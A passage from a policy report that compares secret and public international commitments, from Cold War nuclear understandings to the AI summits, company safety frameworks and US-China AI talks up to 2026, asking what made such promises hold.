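Nixon's assurance gave up little in practice. According to the *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), prepared in Kissinger's office, the next generation of American submarines could not be ready before 1978 even with maximum effort, and the Interim Agreement was due to expire in 1977. The United States could have built more submarines of the existing design, but it had no programme to do so. The government could probably have told Congress about the assurance with little political damage.

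Instead, the understandings surfaced in June 1974, days before Nixon was due in Moscow and while Congress was considering impeaching him over Watergate. Senator Henry Jackson, who had long argued that the numbers favoured the Soviet Union, accused the administration of a secret deal. Kissinger denied at a press conference that there were any secret agreements, according to the Michigan State University Libraries' catalogue entry for *Excerpts of press conference* (1974). He maintained that the assurance only described existing American plans and that the definition only clarified the protocol. Both points were defensible, but neither was a reason for senators who had voted on the numbers to learn about the documents from the administration's critics.

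The loss of trust was more serious because the next agreement would be a treaty and need two-thirds of the Senate, whereas the Interim Agreement had needed only a majority in each house. According to the U.S. Defense Department's official history, the administration saw Jackson as key to winning that vote. Paul Nitze, who had represented the Pentagon in the talks and supported the 1972 agreement, resigned in June 1974. The next month Aviation Week (1974) printed his views and Kissinger's as opposing sides of a debate on SALT. Jackson and Nitze both later opposed the SALT II treaty, which the Senate never approved. They also disliked its terms, so the secret understandings were at most one of several reasons for their opposition.

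Secrecy within the American government probably contributed to the problem with the definition. Kissinger settled the submarine issue in Moscow while most of the American delegation, including its technical experts, was in Helsinki. A government history of the summits, held in the Reagan Library, calls the 1972 results a substantial achievement "marred by considerable confusion". If more experts had read the protocol before Nixon signed it, one of them might have asked what "modern" meant.

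### Nixon, Meir and Israel's undeclared bomb

By 1969 Israel was close to having nuclear weapons. It had promised not to introduce them to the Middle East, but Joseph Sisco, an assistant secretary of state, reported that it was rapidly becoming able to make and deploy them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nixon papers show US alarm over Israel's nuclear program*. The National Security Archive's *Middle East* recounts that American officials considered pressuring Israel by delaying delivery of Phantom jets it had bought. Burr and Cohen (2014) write that senior officials nearly all agreed about the danger, but that Nixon overrode them.

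Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, alone at the White House in September 1969. Neither government has published a record of the conversation, so historians have reconstructed what they agreed from what officials wrote and did before and after it. They believe that Israel promised not to test nuclear weapons or announce that it had them, and that in return the United States agreed to stop pressing Israel to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to tolerate an unacknowledged bomb. American visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona ended soon afterwards, and Israel has never joined the treaty.

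In talks in 1968, American and Israeli officials disagreed about what it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons. The Americans argued that a country introduces them by possessing them. Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested that a weapon had not been introduced if nobody had tested or announced it. The 1969 understanding in effect adopted Rabin's meaning, which also made the promise much easier to verify. A nuclear test is hard to hide and an announcement is public, but Washington would have struggled to establish whether Israel had secretly assembled a bomb.

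The arrangement has lasted more than half a century, with one possible breach. In 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the southern ocean that looked like a nuclear test, and many analysts suspect Israel, perhaps with South African help. No American government has publicly accused Israel. The commitment began as a spoken understanding between two leaders, but successive presidents seem to have renewed it in writing. The New Yorker reported in 2018 that every president from Bill Clinton to Donald Trump had signed a secret letter, which Israeli officials took as a promise not to press Israel to give up its weapons.

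It also helped that both governments had their own reasons to want silence. An announcement might have pushed Arab governments to seek their own weapons or Soviet protection. It would also have embarrassed Washington at a time when, as Cohen and Burr point out in *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006), it was uncertain whether other countries would ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The understanding secretly exempted Israel from a public rule that the United States was asking everyone else to accept, and Arab governments have complained about this double standard ever since. Governments that quietly exempted an ally from a public limit on AI could expect similar complaints, and the exemption would give other signatories a reason to seek exemptions too.

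### The confidential arrangement over Parchin

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suspected that Iran had once tested explosives for a nuclear weapon at Parchin, a military site near Tehran. In July 2015, alongside the main nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA signed a Road-map for settling questions about such past work. The published Road-map (IAEA, 2015) said that the two had agreed on a "separate arrangement" for Parchin but did not give its terms.

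The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, regarded the confidentiality as routine. He explained in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* that he was legally obliged to protect the arrangement, as he was with hundreds of others. Governments let inspectors into sensitive sites partly because they trust the agency not to publish what inspectors learn. However, Gerami (2015) noted in *Iran Debates the IAEA Roadmap* that Iran was insisting on more secrecy than in its previous agreements with the agency, and that members of Iran's own parliament were also concerned about this.

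In August the Associated Press (2015) published what it described as a draft of the arrangement. Two unnamed officials said the draft matched the final version. Under the draft, Iran would use its own equipment to supply photographs, videos and samples from the site. News stories soon reported that Iran would inspect itself. John Boehner, the Republican speaker of the House, asked why the "secret side agreements" had not gone to Congress, according to The Forward's *Nuclear Watchdog Denies ‘Iran Inspects Itself’ Story*. Senators were then deciding whether to support the main deal.

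Amano said that the stories misrepresented the arrangement and that its methods were technically sound, but he could not publish the text to prove it. American officials had given Congress a classified briefing, which critics called insufficient, as The Week reported in *U.N. nuclear watchdog says Iran verification deal 'meets the IAEA requirements'*. Supporters of the deal replied, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, that the Parchin arrangement concerned past work and did not affect how inspectors would monitor Iran in future. This distinction was important but harder to explain than the accusation. Confidentiality put supporters at a disadvantage because they had no text to quote, while their opponents had a leaked draft.

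A law Congress had passed earlier that year also gave the opponents a legal argument. It required the president to submit the nuclear agreement together with any side agreements. In September the House voted that Barack Obama had not complied, because he had not sent the IAEA's arrangements. The administration answered that it did not have them. That month Senate Democrats blocked a resolution rejecting the deal, so the deal survived.

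The arrangement seems to have worked about as well as it could. In September Amano visited the suspect building, which no one from the agency had done before, as he told reporters in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* (2015). He found it empty and recently renovated. Satellite photographs showed that Iran had been altering the site for years, so much of the evidence had probably gone. Even so, the arrangement, which critics described as self-inspection, produced a finding against Iran. The IAEA concluded in December that its evidence, including the samples, did not support Iran's explanation of what the building had been for.

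### The Leap Day understanding

American and North Korean officials met in Beijing in February 2012, two months after North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-il, died. On 29 February their governments announced the results in separate statements. North Korea would suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at its Yongbyon site, and would readmit IAEA inspectors. The United States would send 240,000 tons of food.

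Washington's statement covered all nuclear activities at Yongbyon and said the inspectors would also confirm that a reactor there was disabled, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *North Korea agreed to suspend nuclear activities* (2012). North Korea's statement mentioned only enrichment. It also said that the country's restraint would last "while productive dialogues continue", as the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Agrees to Nuclear Halt* reported, so North Korea could end the suspension by declaring the talks unproductive. It added that future talks would give priority to lifting sanctions and supplying reactors, which the American statement left out.

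But the understanding broke down over the moratorium on long-range missile launches. Both statements referred to it, as the New Paradigms Forum's *Unpacking the U.S.-DPRK Leap Day “Agreement”* points out, but neither mentioned satellites. On 16 March North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite in April to mark the centenary of the birth of its founder, Kim Il Sung.

A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit uses essentially the same technology as a long-range missile. The Los Angeles Times' *Despite food aid pact, North Korea plans April satellite launch* (2012) noted that North Korea had also described launches in 1998 and 2009 as satellite launches. A military missile needs a warhead that can survive re-entering the atmosphere, but engineers can learn most of the rest from a satellite launcher. The UN Security Council had dealt with this ambiguity in 2009 by forbidding North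 Korea to launch anything using ballistic missile technology. If both governments had used that wording on 29 February, it would clearly have covered the satellite.

The American negotiator, Glyn Davies, wrote in the Council of American Ambassadors' *North Korea's New Leadership Fails its First Diplomatic Test* that he had said during the talks that any launch, including a civilian one, would be a deal breaker. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but his warning does not prove that North Korea accepted the condition, and there was no agreed text to settle the question. Arms Control Wonk's *Rockets and the Leap Day Deal* (2012) argued that two unilateral statements were not really a deal, because the negotiators had never sat down and argued over specific words.

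North Korea launched the rocket on 13 April. It broke into about 20 pieces over the Yellow Sea (Kim, *N. Korea Launches Rocket, Kills U.S. Deal*, 2012). Washington cancelled the food aid and the Security Council condemned the launch. The deal had lasted about six weeks.

Analysts disagreed about whether North Korea had misjudged Washington or deceived it. Brookings' *North Korea there they go again* suggested that Pyongyang may have thought the Americans wanted a freeze so badly that they would accept its distinction between satellites and missiles. The decision to launch may also have come from Kim Jong-il, in which case his young successor could not easily have reversed it. Davies saw the launch as bad faith. The public record can't settle this, partly because there was no signed text covering satellites, which would have made it much harder to claim a misunderstanding.

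An agreement to limit AI could also fail if the parties don't define a key word. If two governments agreed not to train "military" models above a certain size, either could train one and call it a scientific project. American and Chinese accounts of their AI talks have differed, but agreeing on definitions matters more than issuing matching statements.

### What made the difference

| Case | Promise | Could the partner see compliance? | Once or continuing? | Left out | Result |
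|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Turkey, 1962 | US removes its missiles | Yes | Once | Allies, Congress, most US officials | Kept, slightly late |
| Nixon-Meir, 1969 | Israel neither tests nor declares weapons | Mostly | Continuing | Congress, most US officials, other states | Has lasted, with one suspected test |
| SALT I assurance, 1972 | US forgoes 54 submarine launchers | Yes | Five years | Congress | Kept, but disclosure damaged trust |
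| Leap Day, 2012 | North Korea stops launches, tests and enrichment | Launches and tests, yes; enrichment, only with inspectors | Continuing | Nobody, as far as the statements went | Collapsed in six weeks |
| Parchin, 2015 | Iran helps the IAEA examine a site | Yes | Once | Congress, Iran's parliament | Carried out, but opponents used it against the main deal |

The secret promises that governments kept were ones their partners could see them keep. A partner can watch trucks remove missiles, monitor a known shipyard during the years it takes to build a submarine, and detect the tremors from a nuclear test. Visible conduct is not enough if the parties disagree about what they promised, as they did in the Leap Day deal, when North Korea announced its launch four weeks in advance.

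A single act is also easier to promise in secret than lasting restraint. Once the Jupiters had been scrapped, a later president could break the promise only by deploying new missiles. The Nixon-Meir understanding had to last through many changes of government on both sides. It probably lasted because neither side ever had much to gain by breaking it, and because it let Israel keep the weapons it cared about. An agreement to limit AI training would instead require each government to give up something it wanted.

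Leaving out people who could block an agreement was riskier than leaving out the public. Turkey had to consent to the removal of the Jupiters, and Washington gave it military aid in return. Congress had to approve SALT I and could have rejected the Iran deal, so members who resented the concealment could have voted against either agreement. By contrast, Congress had no vote on the Nixon-Meir understanding, and no one else who disliked it could stop it.

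A limit on AI training would probably have to last for years, and the other side would probably find it hard to observe. No secret promise in the table had both features. The Jupiter promise is a better guide to a one-off step that the other side can watch, such as dismantling a particular computing cluster.

### The agreements nobody has found

Historians can't count secret agreements that remain secret, and the ones they know about may be unusual. The Jupiter deal came to light because several participants lived long enough to talk about it and the collapse of the Soviet Union opened some of its archives. Without Dobrynin's cables, the best evidence would still be Robert Kennedy's denials and a few ageing officials' memories. Other spoken promises of the Cold War may not have left as much evidence.

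Even the Jupiter record is incomplete. Burr and Nuti found that dozens of documents were still missing from the State Department files 60 years later, partly because officials had reclassified papers around 2001. Rusk's notes of his telephone calls during the crisis have not survived. The final exchange of notes between Washington and Ankara remains classified, although the missiles were scrapped in 1963.

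The missing cases could bias the record in either direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments made 100 secret agreements and kept 80 of them. If half of the broken agreements become public because the injured party complains, but only a tenth of the kept ones do, historians would find 10 broken agreements and 8 kept ones. They would conclude that governments keep fewer than half of their secret agreements. If instead negotiators reveal half of the kept agreements out of pride and hide nine-tenths of the broken ones out of embarrassment, historians would find 40 kept and 2 broken, and would conclude that governments almost always keep their secret agreements.

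Sorensen and Bundy eventually described a successful secret promise in which they had taken part, while the SALT I understandings came out because the administration's opponents wanted to discredit them. Other promises may have lapsed quietly when a leader died or lost an election, leaving no one with a grievance or a wish to boast. Such lapses would be especially hard to find if the promises were spoken, and they are among the most likely ways for a private promise about AI to fail.

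## Public declarations without inspection

Summit declarations are public, so nobody has to wait for an archive to open to learn what governments promised. Without inspectors, however, it can be just as hard to learn what they did next. Three promises from before the AI summits show how far openness can make up for a lack of inspection. The summit declarations since 2023, and the safety promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, depend almost entirely on openness.

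### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its short-range, ground-launched nuclear weapons. It would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for battlefields, on surface ships and attack submarines under normal circumstances. Nobody had negotiated a treaty, but Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar promises, including an end to nuclear artillery shells and mines. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed them for Russia and promised to eliminate a third of its tactical nuclear weapons at sea and half of its nuclear warheads for air defence missiles.

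The United States completed its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying the weapons in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says the promises could not be verified but credits them with removing perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service.

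The Russian part of that figure is uncertain. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons, so even an honest count of destroyed warheads would not have shown how many remained. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had never said publicly what had become of its nuclear artillery shells, mines and air defence warheads. Two years later a Russian general said the country had cut its tactical weapons by 60 percent in the missile defence troops, 50 percent in the air force and 30 percent on nuclear submarines. Those cuts are close to what Yeltsin had promised, but no outsider could verify them.

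American officials have since changed their assessment. Their 2017 compliance report omitted the complaint, and a later report found that Russia was keeping its 1991 promises, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. None of these judgements rested on an inspection. The US government's *Executive Summary of 2020 CR Findings* (2020) also uses the milder phrase "not adhering" for a state that breaks a political commitment of this kind, and reserves "violate" for legal obligations.

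Both governments had reasons to withdraw the weapons whatever the other did. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow's main concern was control over tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus as the Soviet Union broke up. The gain from cheating (*g* in the earlier inequality) was small for many of these weapons, so the promise could hold even if cheating was unlikely to be detected.

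Skipping inspection also saved time. Small teams on both sides wrote the promises, and Washington kept the State Department out until the last moment. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, long before negotiators could have finished a treaty with inspectors. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a precaution that each government already has its own reasons to take, such as protecting its most capable models from theft.

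### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a government gains by cheating. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. A member that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that also did ordinary pharmaceutical research. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. The United States raised its suspicions publicly in 1980 but could not prove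 them. Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses this history to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. It says the countries complying with the convention "never saw the defection coming". That is slightly too strong, since the United States suspected a breach within eight years, but the programme still continued through the 1980s.

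Without inspectors, honest governments also struggled to convince others that they were complying. The United States publicly renounced its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, still believed that the Americans had a secret programme like his own. He changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have since agreed to submit annual declarations about their laboratories, but many fail to do so. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while learning commercial and biodefence secrets. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and data centres pose a similar problem for AI.

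### The Obama-Xi pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a promise that outsiders had a better chance of checking. They announced at the White House that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its own companies an advantage. The promise still allowed ordinary spying on governments. They agreed to regular ministerial talks and a hotline, but not to inspections.

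Private security firms did some of the checking anyway, because companies pay them to find intruders. CrowdStrike reported that in the three weeks after the pledge, hackers it linked to the Chinese government tried to break into seven of its customers in technology and pharmaceuticals, starting a day after the announcement. In June 2016, FireEye reported that monthly break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, although 13 groups had remained active since the pledge.

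FireEye's figures make it hard to credit the pledge for the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge was made. American pressure is one explanation. Prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014, and in the summer of 2015 officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the army and fighting corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private clients. Or the hackers may have become more skilled and harder to detect, in which case intrusions fell less than FireEye's count did. The pledge probably reinforced a decline that had other causes, and the threat of sanctions probably did more than publicity to bring the pledge about.

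The decline did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security over hacking campaigns that included break-ins at more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. Britain and other allies made their own accusations the same day, and Britain cited a similar promise China had made to it in 2015. China denied the charges.

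Publishing the terms clearly helped, because it let allies say which promise China had broken. But it is hard to show that the breach did China much harm. The United States had listed cyber theft among its reasons for tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, along with several other complaints that might have been enough by themselves.

The wording also made violations difficult to prove. Security firms can detect an intrusion and often work out who was responsible, but whether it violated the pledge depended on what the thief meant to do with the files.

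### Four AI summits

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Each produced a political commitment that governments published at once.

| Summit | Signatories of the governments' text | Notable absences | Most specific promise | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No government that attended | Support an international network of research on AI safety | Further summits and an international scientific report |
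| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 nations, including the US and UK | China | Develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks | Work to continue before the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | US and UK | Set up observatories on AI's effects on jobs and energy use | The observatories and the next summit |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the US, China and the UK | No leading AI power | Cooperate under seven broad headings | Voluntary cooperation and the next summit |

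The Seoul ministers made the clearest promise. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, including agreeing when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, such as by helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon. The Paris declaration nine months later contained no such thresholds. This failure was public, but none of the governments appears to have faced consequences for it.

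The two governments that refused to sign the Paris declaration gave quite different reasons. The British said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, used a speech at the summit to warn against excessive regulation.

A year later both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) says it is nonbinding and appeared a day later than expected. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists the declaration's headings, including wider access to AI, secure and trusted systems, science and economic growth. It would be hard to say how a government could break a promise to cooperate on these. Three more countries joined after the summit.

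Governments had also negotiated this public text in private. The Council of the EU circulated a draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), to member states with restrictions on who could read it and a blank space for the number of countries.

Across the four summits, governments seem to have given up precision to get more signatures. Ministers promised the most in Seoul, where China did not sign, and the least in New Delhi, where almost everyone did. This is what one would expect if governments weaken a text until nobody has a strong reason to refuse it. But four summits are too few to prove a pattern, and the hosts had different priorities. India, for example, wanted to talk about development more than catastrophe.

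### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies made the most detailed promises of the summit series. On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, agreed to a text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. Each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit that set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explained how the company would stay below them. In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

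The text also required a way to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. But each company set its own thresholds and judged its own models. It could withhold information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of disclosing it. The companies also said that their approaches "may evolve", provided that they published their reasons, so even the promise not to build a dangerous model could be revised.

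The promise to publish a safety framework was the easiest to check. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Twelve have published frameworks that METR counts as safety policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists IBM and Samsung as partial cases. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

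The deadline was February 2025. In July 2026 Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anyone can detect this breach online, so *p* in the inequality is close to 1. Both companies have ignored the promise for more than a year, which suggests that *c*, the loss if others notice, is small for them. It may be larger for the biggest American developers, which all published something.

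### The Chinese companies' parallel pledge

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments in China. Singer (2025) found in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that parts of the two texts were identical. Signatories to both promised to test models for severe dangers by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to be open about what the models can and cannot do.

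The two texts differ mainly on when a company would stop. The Seoul text is built around thresholds and what a company will do on reaching them. The Chinese text has more on securing data and infrastructure and on releasing models openly, but focuses less on red lines. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive while it was trying to revive the economy.

The Chinese pledge may still have more force than its wording implies. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology organised it, and the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 helped shape later Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that ignores the pledge risks annoying a ministry that may soon regulate it. But outsiders would struggle to see whether this pressure works. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that neither DeepSeek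 nor Alibaba had published a full safety framework, and it attributed much of their rating to Chinese regulation rather than their own safety policies.

### How companies score against their promises

Several groups have tried to measure compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. They broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 percent of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

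The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that someone could steal to run a trained model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this measure, and the average was about 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but that is inconsistent with its other figures.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

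A company can keep a promise and still score low. One that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero, and it might stay silent because describing security measures in detail can help an attacker. High scores are also hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many got full marks because they made no such products. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the promises had changed companies' behaviour.

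The Seoul frameworks fared worse under a stricter standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework, which ranked third.

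Those industries had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are unsurprising. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the weakness was a choice. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development, which makes it impossible for an outsider to show that a company has broken its promise.

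Some companies also weakened their promises when they revised them. A draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds. Google DeepMind had named a doubling in the pace of AI research as a warning sign, but later replaced the number with a vaguer phrase. It also began to let a release be justified partly by how little risk the model added beyond that of competitors' models.

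Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and METR's *Published company policies* lists eight later versions, five of them from 2026. The February 2026 version dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained the change at length, which met the Seoul requirement to give reasons, but the change removed much of what had made the original promise valuable.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute. In some cases, a pause now depended on what competitors did. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

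These grades cover safety in general, and only one indicator concerns the Seoul promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A panel more sceptical of that risk might have graded more generously. The finding that companies weakened their pledges depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the documents.

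When the watchdog group The Midas Project graded companies on their Seoul promises, Anthropic received the highest mark, a B-, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their largest models in 2025, after improving the year before.

### Does a vague text cost anything to sign?

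Critics of public declarations say that governments and companies lose nothing by signing vague texts or ignoring them. The record supports much of this. The Soviet government signed a precise ban and broke it for two decades. The Seoul ministers' thresholds never appeared, and six companies missed a simple publishing deadline without obvious harm to themselves. Surveys suggest that voters punish broken promises, but few voters have heard of the Seoul commitments.

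The companies' choices also suggest that signing the Seoul text carried few consequences. Meta and xAI both accepted it. When the European Union offered a code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with its AI law, Meta declined to sign and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies can object to the European code for many reasons, including its rules on copyright, but Meta and xAI were clearly more careful about a text that regulators would use.

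Defenders reply that a public text gives journalists, legislators and researchers a standard to apply, and there is good evidence for this too. At Bletchley, a smaller group of governments and leading companies had also agreed on government testing of new models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the major developers had not given Britain's AI safety institute access for this testing. By the end of the year, the British institute and its American counterpart had published results from pre-release tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models. The companies may have been planning to allow these tests anyway, but the missing access would hardly have been news without a public promise.

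The scoring studies also depended on published promises, and companies show some signs of caring about the results. Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's latest survey. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that it was already affecting companies' internal discussions, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so. Mistral responded to its failing grade by arguing that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. That complaint is reasonable, but it does not explain why Mistral never published the framework it had promised.

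China's refusal to sign in Seoul, and Britain's and the United States' in Paris, are weaker evidence for defenders of such declarations than they first appear. These governments evidently saw some disadvantage in signing, but it may have had little to do with safety obligations. The Trump administration probably did not want to endorse what it saw as a European approach to regulation, and it could refuse for that reason even if the text required nothing of it. Its endorsement in New Delhi a year later suggests that it had objected to the Paris document and its politics rather than to being held to a promise.

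The defenders' best evidence is that legislators have begun to turn voluntary promises into law. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The European code also calls for frameworks. Both could have been adopted without the Seoul summit, but by the time they took effect, a dozen companies had already shown they could write such documents.

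Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it remains unclear what would count as a violation under California law. A company that faces fines for breaking its own framework also has a reason to replace "we will" with "we may", as xAI did in 2025. Legislators can counter this incentive only by specifying what a framework must contain, or by giving someone outside the company the right to check.

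## The US-China AI talks from 2023 to 2026

China and the United States have both signed broad summit declarations on AI, and since 2023 they have also been talking to each other directly. Both governments say they have agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control, hold an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel. The US government says they have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. The talks are private, and the two governments have not always announced the same results.

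| Date | Event | What stayed private | What became public, and through whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and October 2023 | AI companies' scientists meet Chinese experts in Geneva | The meetings themselves, for several months | A newspaper report in January 2024 |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet near San Francisco | Their conversation | Both governments announce expert talks |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | The discussion | Separate readouts |
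| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | The preparatory talks | Both governments publish the nuclear statement |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Their conversation | American interviews, then China's Foreign Ministry |
| 20–26 September 2026 | Talks in New York, summit in Washington | Details of the American proposal for alerts | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, then both governments |
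| 19–20 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Any agreed wording | A Chinese readout, and interviews with Trump and Bessent |

### Unofficial meetings

In July and October 2023, scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua University, in Geneva. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, had arranged them with the knowledge of American, British and Chinese officials. None of the participants could commit a government to anything, so the secrecy hid no government commitments. It let the participants learn which dangers worried the other side before any official had to take a position.

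Diplomats call unofficial meetings between experts Track II dialogues. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* cites a count of 12 such dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run one with Tsinghua University for years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the organisers attribute its survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust" and argue that it can explore issues before governments have settled their views. The organisers have an interest in believing that their dialogue is useful, and official decisions are hard to trace to particular Track II meetings.

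Some of these groups publish their conclusions. After a dialogue in October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) released a consensus document in which both delegations recognised that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone". Private citizens can sign such a statement much more easily than officials can, because their signatures don't commit either government to anything.

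### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping publicly announced the official talks in November 2023. Six months later, government experts met in Geneva for a day. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American delegation came from the White House and the State and Commerce departments. The Chinese delegation included officials from the Foreign Ministry, several technical and economic ministries, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

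Both readouts described the meeting as constructive but reported different complaints. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts that the Americans reported raising the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese reported objecting to American restrictions on their AI industry. The meeting produced no joint statement or joint project. Both sides tried to look tough in their readouts, even though private talks are supposed to free negotiators from having to do that.

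In Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the discussion drifted towards politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. China's technical ministries were also in Geneva, but according to Geopolitechs they played a supporting role to the Foreign Ministry's department for North America. If Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations with Washington, different delegates might not have changed much.

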